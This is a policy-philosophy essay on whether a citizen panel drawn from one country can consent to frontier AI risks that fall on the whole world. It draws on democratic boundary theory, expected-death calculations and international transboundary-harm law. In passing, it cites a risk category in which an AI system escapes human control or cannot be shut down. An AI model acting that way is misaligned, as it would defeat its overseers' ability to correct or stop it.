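# Whether a national citizen panel can consent to AI risks borne by the whole world

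## What a national panel would approve and who would bear the risk

Frontier AI refers to the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A few companies build them, and governments are still working out who should decide whether the risks are acceptable. Some proposals would give part of that decision to a citizen panel, whose members are chosen by lottery from one country's population. They hear evidence, deliberate, and then decide or advise.

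An accident or attack involving a frontier AI system could kill people far from the panel's country. People who bear a risk but are not part of the public the panel is drawn from are outsiders to its decision. For the worst risks, most of humanity would be outsiders.

### Frontier AI and catastrophic risk

The systems that count as frontier AI change as the technology advances. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, count a system as frontier if it can perform a wide variety of tasks and matches or exceeds the most advanced models. In 2024 that meant GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini Ultra, but newer systems have since far surpassed them.

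In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank close to the Democratic Party, writes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have a clear lead among AI developers. It also lists Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft, along with Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. It classes every developer it names as American or Chinese. Roughly four in five of the world's people live in neither country.

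The 2026 International AI Safety Report, which the centre quotes, sorts the dangers into misuse (someone uses a system to help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon), malfunction (a system behaves in harmful ways, or even escapes human control) and systemic effects such as mass job loss. Lawmakers reserve the term "catastrophic risk" for the gravest harms, but they define it differently. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require that the deaths, injuries or property damage arise from a single incident, while a federal draft drops that condition, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. A panel's nationality matters most for the most extreme risks, such as an engineered pandemic or an autonomous system that nobody can shut down.

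### How a citizen panel works

Sortition is the selection of a public body's members by lottery. Organisers typically write to thousands of randomly chosen households, then hold a second lottery among the volunteers so that the final group resembles the population in age, sex, region and education. Members read briefings, question experts, discuss the issue in small groups and vote.

Procedures vary between panels. Baobao Zhang, a political scientist planning a public assembly on AI in the United States, described one in Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective*. Expert witnesses write short memos, present them and take questions. Members can vote without passing a test, though the organisers survey them before and after to see whether they have learned anything about AI. In French-speaking Switzerland, 40 citizens met in November 2025 and produced 20 proposals. The EPFL AI Center published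 these in *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), along with a survey of 734 residents.

Arguments that a panel can speak for a public rely heavily on the lottery, which is said to give everyone in the population a chance of selection and to produce a panel that resembles them. Both claims apply only to people on the list from which the organisers draw. A resident of Lagos had no chance of selection in Lausanne, and nobody balanced the Swiss group to resemble Nigerians. This matters little when the subject is AI in Swiss schools, but much more when it is a risk that Nigerians share.

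### Setting a limit, approving a release, giving advice

Proposals for citizen panels on AI often don't specify how much power the panel would have. It could set an acceptable level of risk, approve or refuse a particular release, or advise the officials who make those decisions.

Safety regulators in other industries have long set risk thresholds, which are limits on how much risk they will accept. They treat risk as the likelihood of a harm combined with its severity. Koessler and colleagues give two examples. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. For a British nuclear plant, a yearly risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Choosing such numbers for AI means weighing harms against benefits,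 deciding how much to spend on safety, and deciding what to do about uncertainty. Technical knowledge can inform these choices but not settle them, which is the main reason to think ordinary citizens could make them.

Koessler and colleagues regard regulators as the most legitimate bodies to define risk thresholds, with public consultation as a possible input. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) put 98 statements to 166 specialists, who generally agreed that neither companies nor governments alone should set the thresholds. The questionnaire listed "the public" and "affected people" as separate groups that might give input. These groups largely coincide for a local hazard, but a national public is a small part of the people affected by frontier AI.

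Koessler and colleagues consider estimates of AI risk too unreliable to be the only basis for a release decision. They recommend using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, which are lists of abilities that trigger extra safety measures. A panel might therefore vote for "no more than 1 in a million" and leave specialists to work out which abilities would breach that limit, in which case the specialists would make much of the decision.

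Approving a particular release is harder for a panel. *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* (Xiyue, 2026) shows why by sorting possible tasks according to what each demands. Assemblies are suited to articulating values, including how much risk a society will bear. Xiyue cites the French Citizens' Convention for Climate, which turned an emissions target into concrete policies while debating who should carry the burden. Assemblies are also suited to reviewing afterwards whether institutions acted legitimately. They are not suited to diagnosing a technical incident, which takes speed and specialist knowledge and may involve information that is dangerous to share. For emergencies, Xiyue would have an assembly set the permissible bounds in advance and let officials act within them.

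Xiyue does not discuss release approvals directly, but a release decision involves both kinds of work. Somebody must establish how dangerous the system is, which resembles the technical diagnosis that Xiyue would keep from assemblies, and then judge whether that danger is worth accepting. A panel could plausibly make the judgement if it trusted other people's diagnosis. Xiyue also assumes that "society" is a fixed group that decides how much risk to bear and then bears it. With frontier AI, the group that decides can be much smaller than the group that bears the risk.

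In the most detailed recent design, a national panel would choose constitutions for AI models without approving the models or their risks. *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes a "People's AI Constitution Council" of 100 randomly selected Americans, who would serve two-year terms after a three-month briefing. The council would choose three constitutions, documents that set out the values and rules a developer uses to steer a model's behaviour. AI companies, research organisations and members of the public who gather 100,000 signatures could submit candidates. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, would vet the candidates and test how models trained on them perform. Companies would have to adopt one of the three to get federal contracts, but could otherwise ignore them.

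So the council would set conditions for government purchases, which is close to setting a standard but would not bind a developer willing to forgo government business. Frazier expects the council's influence to spread anyway, because large firms and other buyers would prefer models that meet the same standard. Frazier justifies the council on the grounds that the public "will live with the consequences" of the values chosen, and adds that whoever shapes the model "shapes the world". If so, people in other countries have a similar claim to a place on the council, but the essay does not address that claim.

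Citizen panels on AI have so far only given advice. The Swiss group made proposals, and Zhang's assembly was to recommend an approach to AI risk to the US government. A June 2026 University of Edinburgh report, presented in *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI*, recommends a citizens' assembly to the Scottish and UK governments. Officials remain responsible for the outcome when a panel is advisory, but a government could still cite the panel's advice as proof that "the public" had agreed.

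### Who decides in December 2026

As of December 2026, no country gives a citizen panel power over the release of frontier AI. In the United States, where most of the leading developers are based, companies decide whether to release their models, under growing pressure from the executive branch.

In June, President Trump signed an executive order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It told agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order stated that it authorised no mandatory licensing or preclearance. Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the public lost access to them. Later that month OpenAI held back the full launch of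 GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and in July Axios reported that the administration had approved the launch.

The Center for American Progress argues that these steps amount to licensing in all but name, which the administration disputes. In *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), CNBC cites two unnamed people who describe the government choosing who may use new models, and a White House official who insists that it does not approve companies' releases. The sequence of events supports the centre's reading, but people in the United States and abroad have little to check it against, because the administration had still not published the framework by mid-October. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026), who also wrote the centre's analysis, notes that nobody can tell whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.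 If it does, those governments, which answer to most of the people at risk, may be unable to test a system before its release.

Six developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX) also signed an accord with the White House in September. In December they agreed to hire external safety auditors by the end of that month and to have minimum internal standards for technical controls by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the pledges remain voluntary and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

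Congress is considering stronger measures, but none is law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three, each of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before any advanced model's release. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies and let the Commerce Secretary stop a release that seems unacceptably dangerous. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. A July version would have a new Under Secretary of Commerce write the rules and license the independent organisations that check developers' work (Office of Rep. Trahan, *Frontier Act Section by Section*, 2026).

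All three bills would give the power to officials. Congress could later tell those officials to apply a limit set by a citizen panel, and little else in the process would change. Putting a panel in charge of individual releases would be more difficult. The June order gives the government 30 days, and Frazier's councillors would spend three months learning the subject before they started, so only a standing panel that had already been briefed could decide in time.

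### Expected deaths at home and abroad

Suppose an American panel must decide on a system with a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing an event that kills a tenth of humanity. With 8.2 billion people alive, the event would kill 820 million, so the expected number of deaths is 820 million ÷ 10,000, or 82,000. If deaths are spread evenly across the world's population, the 342 million people of the United States account for about 3,400 of the expected deaths, or about 4 per cent.

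The share depends on the size of the country:

| Country that holds the panel | Population | Expected deaths inside | Expected deaths outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | 9 million | 90 | 81,910 |
| United States | 342 million | 3,420 | 78,580 |
| India | 1.46 billion | 14,600 | 67,400 |

Even a panel drawn from the most populous country would leave more than four-fifths of the expected victims unrepresented. This is a jurisdictional mismatch, meaning that the public that decides on a risk is smaller than the public that bears it.

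The mismatch can reverse a decision. In a hypothetical case, the release would bring the United States $100 billion in benefits, and the panel would accept one expected death for every $10 million gained. If it counts only American deaths, the expected loss is about $34 billion and the panel approves the release. If it counts all deaths equally, the expected loss is $820 billion and the panel rejects the release, unless people abroad gain at least $720 billion from it. The members could be well informed, fair-minded and perfectly representative of their country in both cases.

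The risk to one person from one release doesn't show how the risk adds up over several releases or how many people could die at once. In the example, a single release gives each person on Earth a 1-in-100,000 chance of death. That lies between the two British nuclear limits, although those apply to a year of a plant's operation. Ten such releases in a year would bring everyone to the level that British regulators call unacceptable. Each release has a 1-in-10,000 chance of killing 820 million people, about 34 million of them American, and otherwise kills nobody.

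Appeals to public approval seldom specify which public must approve. In October 2025 the signatories of the Statement on Superintelligence called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and "strong public buy-in". The Future of Life Institute, which published the wording in *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, does not say whose buy-in would count. Most of the polls that people might cite measure opinion in one country. Hendrix (2026), in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, collects five American surveys from 2026 in which between 55 and 77 per cent of respondents said that AI was moving too fast or that companies should slow down or stop. Four of the five asked specifically about AI in the United States or about US companies. Even if later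 polls found that Americans had changed their minds, they would still measure opinion only in the United States.

### What a yes or a no could do

If the American panel votes yes, its vote could authorise the release by officially allowing it under American law. Consent, by contrast, is permission by which a person, or someone that person has empowered, gives up a claim against being harmed or put at risk. Americans might be said to have empowered the panel through their own institutions, but people in Nigeria or Indonesia have not. Whether the vote can bind them depends on who must agree before one group may endanger another, which philosophers dispute. One response is to widen the lottery to the whole world, though Noema's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* warns that there may be too little time for a global citizens' assembly and calls for starting with a global public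 consultation, run mainly online.

If the panel votes no, outsiders can benefit without having consented, but only if the danger goes away. If no other developer would build a comparable system, the refusal removes all 82,000 expected deaths. But if a company abroad releases an equally dangerous system the following month, the refusal removes almost none of them, and Americans face nearly the same risk from a system their panel has no say over. In most real cases, part of the risk would reappear elsewhere, and how much would depend on how developers and governments in other countries respond.

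## Philosophical arguments about who must agree

Suppose the American panel votes yes to the release described above, which gives every person on Earth a 1-in-100,000 chance of death. The most direct objection from abroad is that nobody there agreed to it. In steps, the argument is:

1. Each person has a claim against others exposing them to a serious risk of death.
2. Only that person, or an agent whom that person has empowered, can give up the claim.
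3. If anyone has empowered the panel, it is the American public.
4. The panel's yes therefore leaves the claims of the other 7.9 billion people standing.

The conclusion is that the release would go ahead without outsiders' consent. Lack of consent alone doesn't make the release wrong. A fire crew, for example, may flood an absent owner's flat to save the building. Defenders of the panel can dispute a step in the argument, or accept the conclusion and argue that the release is justified anyway.

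### What a lottery can empower a panel to do

A person's claim against being put at risk has to start at some level of risk. Someone who plays Russian roulette on a sleeping stranger wrongs the stranger even if the chamber is empty. A driver who passes the stranger's house at the speed limit also creates some chance of killing him, but few people would say the driver wrongs him. Philosophers have not agreed on the level at which the claim begins. The British nuclear limits described earlier suggest that a risk of 1 in 100,000 needs some defence.

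The rule that only an empowered agent can give up someone else's claim seems to have exceptions for people who can't decide for themselves. Parents agree to operations on small children, for example, and doctors treat unconscious patients. Adults in Lagos can decide for themselves, so these exceptions don't cover them. Lagerspetz (2015) argues in *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* that when a parliament appoints someone to speak for future generations, its decisions may improve, but future generations are not taking part, because they cannot authorise anyone. Likewise, an American panel might make a better decision if it asked a member to speak for Nigerians, but Nigerians still wouldn't have agreed to it.

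The American public has probably not authorized the panel to consent either. An equal chance of selection does not give the panel permission, and neither does its resemblance to the population, though supporters of sortition cite both. If a hundred randomly chosen patients accept a risky operation, the hospital learns that most patients would probably accept it, but it still has to ask the next patient for consent.

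A panel's power over Americans would have to come from somewhere else, most plausibly a law passed by Congress. Voters who disliked the panel could then elect people to abolish it. This would give the panel political authority, meaning that Americans would have reason to treat its decision as binding even when they disagreed. But this arrangement is hard to call consent, since many Americans would have voted against the politicians who set the panel up.

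Taken strictly, the argument that each person must consent also counts against the panel at home. An American differs from a Nigerian in having a vote in the system that created the panel. Critics abroad have a stronger case if they ask who is entitled to a say rather than demand each person's consent.

### A say for everyone affected

In political theory, the boundary problem is the question of who belongs in the group that makes a decision. One answer, the all-affected principle, is that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. *The All Affected Interests Principle* (Warren, 2017) links this principle to a Roman maxim that what touches all must be approved by all.

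In *The Democratic Boundary Problem Reconsidered*, Arrhenius imagines that the United States plans a nuclear test and must choose between Nevada, where the fallout would harm only Americans, and a site near the border, where the wind would carry it to Mexico. It holds a national referendum, and a large majority picks the border site. If the right public is whoever lives in the country, the vote was perfectly democratic. Arrhenius also gives a real example, the Barsebäck nuclear plant in southern Sweden. All of Copenhagen lay within 40 kilometres of it, yet Danes had hardly any influence over where Sweden built it, how it was maintained or when it closed.

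Unlike the voters in the nuclear example, members of a citizen panel on AI would run the same individual risk as everyone else, which gives them a motive for caution. But they would weigh that risk against benefits that go mainly to their own country.

The principle is hard to apply because "affected" can mean several things. Goodin (2007), in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives*, argues that a version counting only actual effects is incoherent. Who is actually affected depends on what the group decides, so nobody can draw up the list of voters until the vote is over. Under this version, Nigerians would have a right to a say if the panel approved the release and so put them at risk, but not if it refused and their lives went on as before.

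Goodin therefore counts everyone whom any possible outcome could affect. Since money or time spent on one thing could always have gone to another, this includes nearly everybody in nearly every decision. Goodin accepts that the principle would ideally give "virtually everyone" a vote on "virtually everything". Because that is impossible in practice, Goodin falls back on international law that would let people claim compensation for the harm that others' decisions do them. Compensation is a poor remedy for an event that kills 820 million people, because the dead can't collect it and no company could pay it.

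In *The All-Affected Principle Reconsidered*, Hultin Rosenberg (2020) takes a middle position and would include everyone affected by the foreseeable consequences of decisions that a state has the legal authority and capacity to take. If the law lets the United States block an AI release, and specialists can foresee that the release might cause a global catastrophe, this version includes the whole world.

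Frederick Whelan raised a different difficulty in 1983. Before the affected people can vote, somebody must decide who they are. If that decision should also be democratic, it needs its own list of voters, and so on without end. In an early draft, *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory*, Arrhenius replied that the regress stops once everybody is included, but later withdrew the point because nothing guarantees that the group grows at each step. Arrhenius kept another reply, that no vote is needed because who is affected depends on the facts and on a theory of which interests matter, and people can investigate both.

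In *Democracy's Domain* (2009), David Miller repeats the objection that we can't know who is affected by a decision until we know its outcome. Arrhenius answers with an example of two policies. One makes group X 10 units better off and group Y 10 units worse off, while the other makes X 5 units better off and leaves Y as it was. Y has 10 units at stake whichever policy is chosen. On his account, people are affected when the options differ in value for them, so the list of voters doesn't depend on the result.

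If the worst case of a release could kill anyone, most of the boundary problem is settled, since any sensible theory counts death as an effect. The likelihood of that worst case remains open. Arrhenius suggests adjusting people's influence to the probability that their interests are at stake. Whoever estimates the danger would then also decide how much say outsiders get, and a developer that reported a lower risk would reduce its critics' share of the vote.

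Some supporters of the principle would make each person's power proportional to their stake. In the earlier example, the release brings Americans $100 billion, or about $292 each if they share it evenly. With a life valued at $10 million, a 1-in-100,000 chance of death costs each person $100. An American therefore gains $192 overall, while an outsider who gets no benefit loses $100. Each American would have nearly twice as much say as each outsider, but outsiders outnumber Americans 23 to 1 and would together outweigh them by about 12 to 1.

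Lagerspetz shows that a national panel isn't necessarily the next best option if a worldwide vote is impossible. The reasons that rule out a vote of all humanity may also count against a vote of one country, and the principle does not determine which smaller group should replace the full one. A panel drawn from twenty small countries might be a better substitute than one drawn from the United States.

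### A say for everyone bound by the rules

The narrower all-subjected principle holds that everyone bound by a decision's rules, and only they, should have a say in it. Lagerspetz cites Olympe de Gouges, who argued during the French Revolution that if women could be sent to the scaffold, they should be able to sit in the assembly. Approving an AI release places no duty on a woman in Nigeria, so on a simple reading the principle gives her no say, even if the system later kills her.

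Miller suggests that the principle would leave voting rights roughly as they are. Arrhenius doubts this, because anyone who went to South Africa and broke the law there could be prosecuted, so in one sense South African law binds everybody. Goodin, in *Proximity Principle, Adieu*, adds that states already claim the power to prosecute foreigners abroad for counterfeiting their currency or planning terrorism.

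The principle that people should have a say in decisions that legally bind them gives an odd result when applied to AI. Approving a model's release binds almost nobody abroad, but a refusal backed by export controls could bind many people, because those controls can limit what buyers in other countries may do. Outsiders would then have a stronger claim to a say in the refusal than in the release that might kill them. This is a good reason to think that being legally bound is the wrong test for who should have a say in decisions about risk.

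Abizadeh (2008), in *Democratic Theory and Border Coercion*, applies a version of the principle across borders. Coercion puts one person under another's will, so a state that coerces people must justify itself to them through a process in which they can take part. Because border controls coerce foreigners as well as citizens, foreigners should share in deciding them. Abizadeh concludes that the public in democratic theory is "in principle unbounded". Miller, in *Why Immigration Controls Are Not Coercive*, replies that keeping people out prevents them from doing something but does not coerce them, so it gives them no democratic rights. *Democratic Legitimacy and Coercively Enforced Borders* also criticises Abizadeh's argument, holding that a state owes democratic justification only to people it coerces involuntarily and indefinitely.

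Abizadeh's argument doesn't apply neatly to AI. If an approved system causes a pandemic, its victims die through an accident or a crime, and nobody has forced them to obey the United States. But like the people the second critic has in mind, outsiders never volunteered for the risk and cannot escape it.

Miller also defends bounded publics on the grounds that citizens deliberate well when they trust one another and share enough ethical views to be persuaded by each other's arguments, which is easier within a nation than across the world. The political philosopher Anna Stilz makes a related case, summarised by Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*. She argues that self-determination starts with a group that shares values and priorities, and that letting in affected outsiders who don't share them can undermine it. She also warns that inclusion may not protect people, since a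 minority can have a vote and still lose. For example, a global majority could approve an AI release that a small country fears.

These are good reasons for letting Americans decide how to run American schools. They are weaker when a decision could destroy other societies, because Nigerians, for example, also have their own values and priorities to live by, and the decision could kill them. Stilz's argument for self-determination therefore also supports limits on what one self-governing people may do to another.

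### A veto for eight billion people

If outsiders keep their claims against an AI release until each of them permits it, one refusal is enough to stop it. The same rule would ground every aircraft that flies over a foreign town and close any laboratory that handles dangerous viruses, because almost every useful activity puts strangers at risk and at least one of them would always object.

Supporters of the all-affected principle face a version of this problem too. The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick imagined four men proposing to one woman. Her choice affects all of them, but nobody thinks the five should vote on it. Arrhenius replies that a say can be a vote, a veto or a chance to speak, and that the woman's interest in choosing her spouse is vital enough to give her a veto. By that reasoning, people's interest in staying alive presumably gives them a veto too.

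One solution is to ignore risks to an individual below a certain size, which works for aircraft but not for a possible catastrophe. A hazard that reliably killed 82,000 people scattered around the world would give each person the same 1-in-100,000 risk as the panel's release, which would kill either 820 million people or nobody. A society could recover from the steady losses but might not recover from the catastrophe, so a limit on each individual's risk cannot be the only test.

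Countries solve this problem more generally at home by replacing unanimous agreement with a fair vote. People who lose accept the result because they had the same chance as others to influence it. By this reasoning, a decision does not need every outsider's permission. But this does not justify limiting the vote to Americans, and outsiders who ask only for a share in the decision are not asking for a veto.

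### Risks traded and benefits shared

Countries routinely put each other at risk. Swedish reactors endangered Danes, and smoke from Danish power stations could drift over Sweden. If each country accepts such risks from the other, perhaps neither needs to ask permission.

This defence is plausible for ordinary hazards that countries impose on each other in roughly equal amounts, but the risks countries impose through frontier AI are far from equal. The developers that the Center for American Progress lists are all American or Chinese. Nigeria has no comparable system that could endanger the United States, and the everyday risks it creates could not kill a tenth of humanity.

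The defence fits the United States and China better, since each could endanger the other with AI. Even so, an exchange of risks can leave both sides worse off than if neither had taken part. Goodin argues more generally that when two parties' actions affect each other, both can often do better by deciding together. On that view, reciprocal risk is a reason for Washington and Beijing to decide jointly. The defence also leaves out countries that build no AI but are exposed to the risks from both.

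Defenders can also point out that outsiders will share in the benefits, including new medicines and cheaper services. In the example, the release passes a test that counts everyone equally once people abroad gain $720 billion. That is about $92 each, against a risk valued at $100, so the average outsider still loses while the average American gains $192 on net. Outsiders break even only if their total gain reaches about $786 billion. Everyone bears the risk, but the benefits may go mostly to people who can pay for AI services.

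People should have a say in decisions that affect them, even when those decisions clearly benefit them. Fung and Gray describe an argument by Emma Saunders-Hastings and Rob Reich about the Gates Foundation, which spent some $100 million on AIDS treatment and care in Botswana. Deaths from AIDS fell, but infant and maternal deaths rose, and some critics say the better-paid AIDS work drew staff away from primary care. Saunders-Hastings and Reich hold that people in Botswana should have had influence over the programme even if it had done only good, because it is disrespectful to decide for other adults what is good for them.

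Taking part in an arrangement may even strengthen a person's claim to a say in it. Fung and Gray also discuss Laura Valentini, who lived in Britain as a non-citizen during the Brexit referendum and could not vote. Valentini argues that such residents deserved some influence because they helped to sustain the country's cooperative arrangements, and that being affected was not enough by itself. A similar argument might cover the people around the world who wrote much of the text on which AI companies trained their models. However, writing a web page that a company later copies is a weak form of cooperation.

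### Justifying a risk without asking

The panel's defenders might stop claiming that it can consent for outsiders and instead promise a decision that outsiders could reasonably accept. Members would hear foreign witnesses, count a death in Lagos the same as one in Chicago, and publish their reasons. In the earlier example, counting deaths equally was enough to change the answer from yes to no.

Philosophers disagree about whether that would be enough. Abizadeh contrasts a liberal view that power must be justifiable to everyone subject to it with a democratic view that those people must actually take part in justifying it. An enlightened autocrat could pass the liberal test. Joseph Carens, writing about immigration in the same collection as Fung and Gray, thinks the content of the decision matters more than who takes part, because human rights and justice limit what any public may choose.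 *Against the Principle of All Affected Interests* also supports this emphasis, arguing that the principle's defenders have not made clear what is wrong with being affected by other people's decisions. When the risk is lethal, the obvious wrong is being put in danger for someone else's gain, and a seat on the panel wouldn't remove that wrong.

Justification is the most practical of these replies, and a panel that took it seriously would be much better than one that ignored foreigners. Its weakness is that members who stand to gain would decide what people who stand to lose could reasonably accept, and those people would have no way to correct them. Critics of solar geoengineering tests have raised similar objections. States do have some legal duties to consult their neighbours about dangerous projects, but they can still ignore what their neighbours say.

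### What outsiders lose when a panel refuses

A refusal also deprives people abroad of the system's benefits. Suppose the system would help develop medicines that save 100,000 lives outside the United States. Releasing it would cause 78,580 expected deaths there, so a refusal would leave people abroad worse off by about 21,400 expected lives. They have no more say in a refusal than in an approval.

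On Arrhenius's definition, outsiders deserve the same say whether the panel approves or refuses the risk, because they have the same interests at stake either way. Lagerspetz takes it as clear that only harms can create a right to participate, which would usually give outsiders a say only over approvals.

The consent argument also treats approving a system's release differently from refusing it. People have a claim against being put in danger, but they don't usually have a claim to a product that someone else decides not to sell. The argument needs some such difference to work. If releasing and withholding a system both required everyone's permission, the panel would have to choose one and would wrong someone either way.

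The difference is smaller in some cases. Withdrawing a system that foreign hospitals already rely on looks more like doing harm than declining to release a new one does. If the United States used export controls or threats to stop other countries from building their own systems, it would be restricting their choices as well as its own. Anyone who believes that rich countries have a strong duty to save lives abroad will think that withholding a cure wrongs people even if they had no prior claim to the system.

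A panel can reverse a refusal next year but can't reverse an engineered pandemic. Reversing a refusal still won't bring back anyone who died waiting for a medicine. The difference favours a temporary refusal while evidence improves, but it doesn't justify a permanent one, and it matters less if a developer elsewhere releases the same system.

### What writers on AI governance have concluded

Research on AI governance often starts from something close to the all-affected principle. In *Democratising AI*, Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023) write that democratic governance aims to make decisions about AI reflect the will and preferences of the people affected. They think public discussion could help with questions such as acceptable risk thresholds. They propose putting such questions to a group chosen by sortition from the affected region, "or even the global population", and say this would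 give the result democratic legitimacy.

By that standard, an American panel is the wrong group to approve a global risk. Frontier AI would call for a global assembly because it affects the whole world. Seger and colleagues define legitimacy as acceptance that the process was fair and well considered, which is easier to achieve than consent. But they don't explain how a lottery could authorise a few hundred people to speak for billions who may never have heard of it. A global assembly would fix the mismatch between who decides and who bears the risk, but someone would still have to give it authority.

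Tallberg, Erman and colleagues (2023) suggest more tentatively, in *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, that AI governance may be democratically legitimate only if the people it affects have had some influence on it, through open consultations or representatives. They expect democratic procedures to differ at the global level. They also distinguish democracy, which concerns who has power over whom, from justice, which concerns who owes what to whom. A national panel that counted foreign and domestic deaths equally could do well on justice but badly on democracy, although neither they nor Seger and colleagues discuss such a panel.

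## What international law asks of a state that authorises risk abroad

Lawyers have dealt with a smaller version of the panel's problem for about a century. When a government permits a factory, dam or reactor that harms people in another country, the legal term is transboundary harm. The rules apply to governments, but a panel given power by an act of Congress would be part of the American state, so other countries could treat its consent as an American decision.

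### From smelter fumes to the climate

The founding case concerned a lead and zinc smelter at Trail in British Columbia, whose sulphur fumes damaged crops and forests in Washington State. Canada and the United States submitted the dispute to a tribunal, which held in 1941 that no state may use its territory, or permit others to use it, in a way that seriously injures another state or people in it. The tribunal awarded compensation and imposed controls on the smelter, but did not close it.

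The International Court of Justice (ICJ) stated the duty more broadly in 1949, after British warships struck mines in Albania's Corfu Channel. It held that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts that violate other states' rights. *Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace* (2026), from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, finds two conditions in the judgment: the state knew of the potential harm, and reasonable action could have prevented or reduced it. A citizen panel would make the first condition easy to prove, because the United States could hardly deny knowing of the risk if the panel's members had voted on a written estimate of a 1-in-10,000 chance of catastrophe.

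Lawyers call the required standard due diligence. A state must take reasonable care, but harm alone doesn't put it in breach. More dangerous activities require more care, and a state can't set the standard for itself. After the American Civil War, the United States claimed damages from Britain over warships, including the *Alabama*, that British yards had built for the Confederacy. Britain argued that it owed only the care governments ordinarily take in their domestic affairs. The arbitrators objected that a government must also amend its laws when they are inadequate. By that reasoning, the United States could not excuse a reckless AI release by pointing out that no American statute allowed it to intervene.

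A dispute over a river added procedural requirements to the duty. In 2005 Uruguay authorised one of the world's largest pulp mills on its border with Argentina, despite strenuous Argentine objections (Payne, *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay*, 2010). In *Case Concerning Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay (Argentina v. Uruguay)* (2010), the International Court of Justice held that general international law requires an environmental impact assessment when an industrial project may do significant harm across a border. *The World Court's Ongoing Contribution to International Water Law* (McIntyre) explains that the court also linked notifying the other state to due diligence. The court found that Uruguay had broken its treaty duties to inform Argentina before authorising the mill. But it found no proof of unlawful pollution and treated its ruling as a sufficient remedy, so the mill kept running.

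Argentina also complained that Uruguay had not properly consulted people living on the Argentine side. The judges found that Uruguay had consulted them, and that the legal texts Argentina relied on did not require it to. That is a discouraging precedent for people abroad who want a say separate from their government's.

In a July 2025 advisory opinion, the same court held that the duty of prevention applies to climate change, rejecting some states' argument that the problem was too global and cumulative. According to a University of Auckland commentary, the judges called for "stringent" due diligence and held that even an activity insignificant in isolation can trigger the duty. They also made precaution part of due diligence, according to a post on the international law blog Völkerrechtsblog, so a state fails in its duty if it disregards plausible signs of serious or irreversible harm. *A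 landmark climate verdict*, by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, explains that states owe these climate duties to the international community as a whole. A country would therefore not need to show that it had suffered special damage before objecting to another's conduct.

The opinion isn't binding and concerns the environment, but it removes two defences that a government approving frontier AI might have used: that the danger is spread too widely for any one country to complain, and that nobody can yet prove how large it is. The comparison is limited because the judges could rely on decades of agreed climate science, while specialists still disagree widely about the probability of an AI catastrophe.

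### The steps a state owes its neighbours

The most detailed list of duties is in the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (2001). The UN General Assembly elects the commission's lawyers to codify and develop international law. States have not turned the articles into a treaty. The Assembly only took note of them, as their former rapporteur Pemmaraju (2023) recalls in *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities*. The articles bind states only where they restate custom, meaning general practice that states accept as law. The basic duty of prevention and the duty to assess risks are well established as custom, but many of the finer details are not.

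The articles cover lawful activities that carry a risk of significant harm abroad, including a "low probability of causing disastrous transboundary harm". The earlier example, a 1-in-10,000 chance of killing 820 million people, seems to qualify. It is harder to say whether an AI release is the kind of activity the articles cover, but we will assume for now that it is.

The state where the activity takes place must require prior **authorisation**, which the International Law Commission defines as permission from governmental authorities. States may choose its form. A panel with statutory power to approve releases could therefore be the authorising body, but an advisory panel or a company's board could not. The June 2026 executive order disclaims any mandatory licensing, so on this supposition the United States would already fail to meet the requirement. Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act would fix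 this by requiring approval before release.

The state next needs a **risk assessment** that covers people, property and the environment in other states. A briefing for an American panel that included 3,420 expected deaths at home but omitted 78,580 abroad would not meet this requirement. National law determines what else the assessment contains. The developer may prepare it, but the commission presumes that the government will designate an authority to evaluate it and take responsibility for the conclusions.

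If the assessment shows a significant risk, the state must notify the countries likely to be affected, send them the technical information behind the assessment and wait up to six months for their replies before deciding. By comparison, the June order gives the American government up to 30 days with a model. For a global risk, nearly every government would be entitled to reply. The commission expected most cases to involve only a few states, but suggests that when many are affected, the information could go through international organisations.

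A state may withhold information vital to its national security or to protecting industrial secrets, but it must still cooperate in good faith and share as much as it can. For frontier AI, this exception could cover most of what a foreign government would want to check, such as the results of tests on whether a model can help make biological weapons, or details of how the developer trained it. The foreign government might learn that a danger exists and roughly how bad it could be, but not enough to test the estimate.

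A country that receives no warning can demand one if it has documented grounds for concern. If the state of origin refuses, it must explain why in writing. If the explanation doesn't satisfy the other country, the state of origin must promptly consult with it on request. During the talks, the state of origin must also take feasible steps to reduce the risk if asked, including suspending the activity for a reasonable period where appropriate. Nigeria could therefore obtain a pause, at least in principle.

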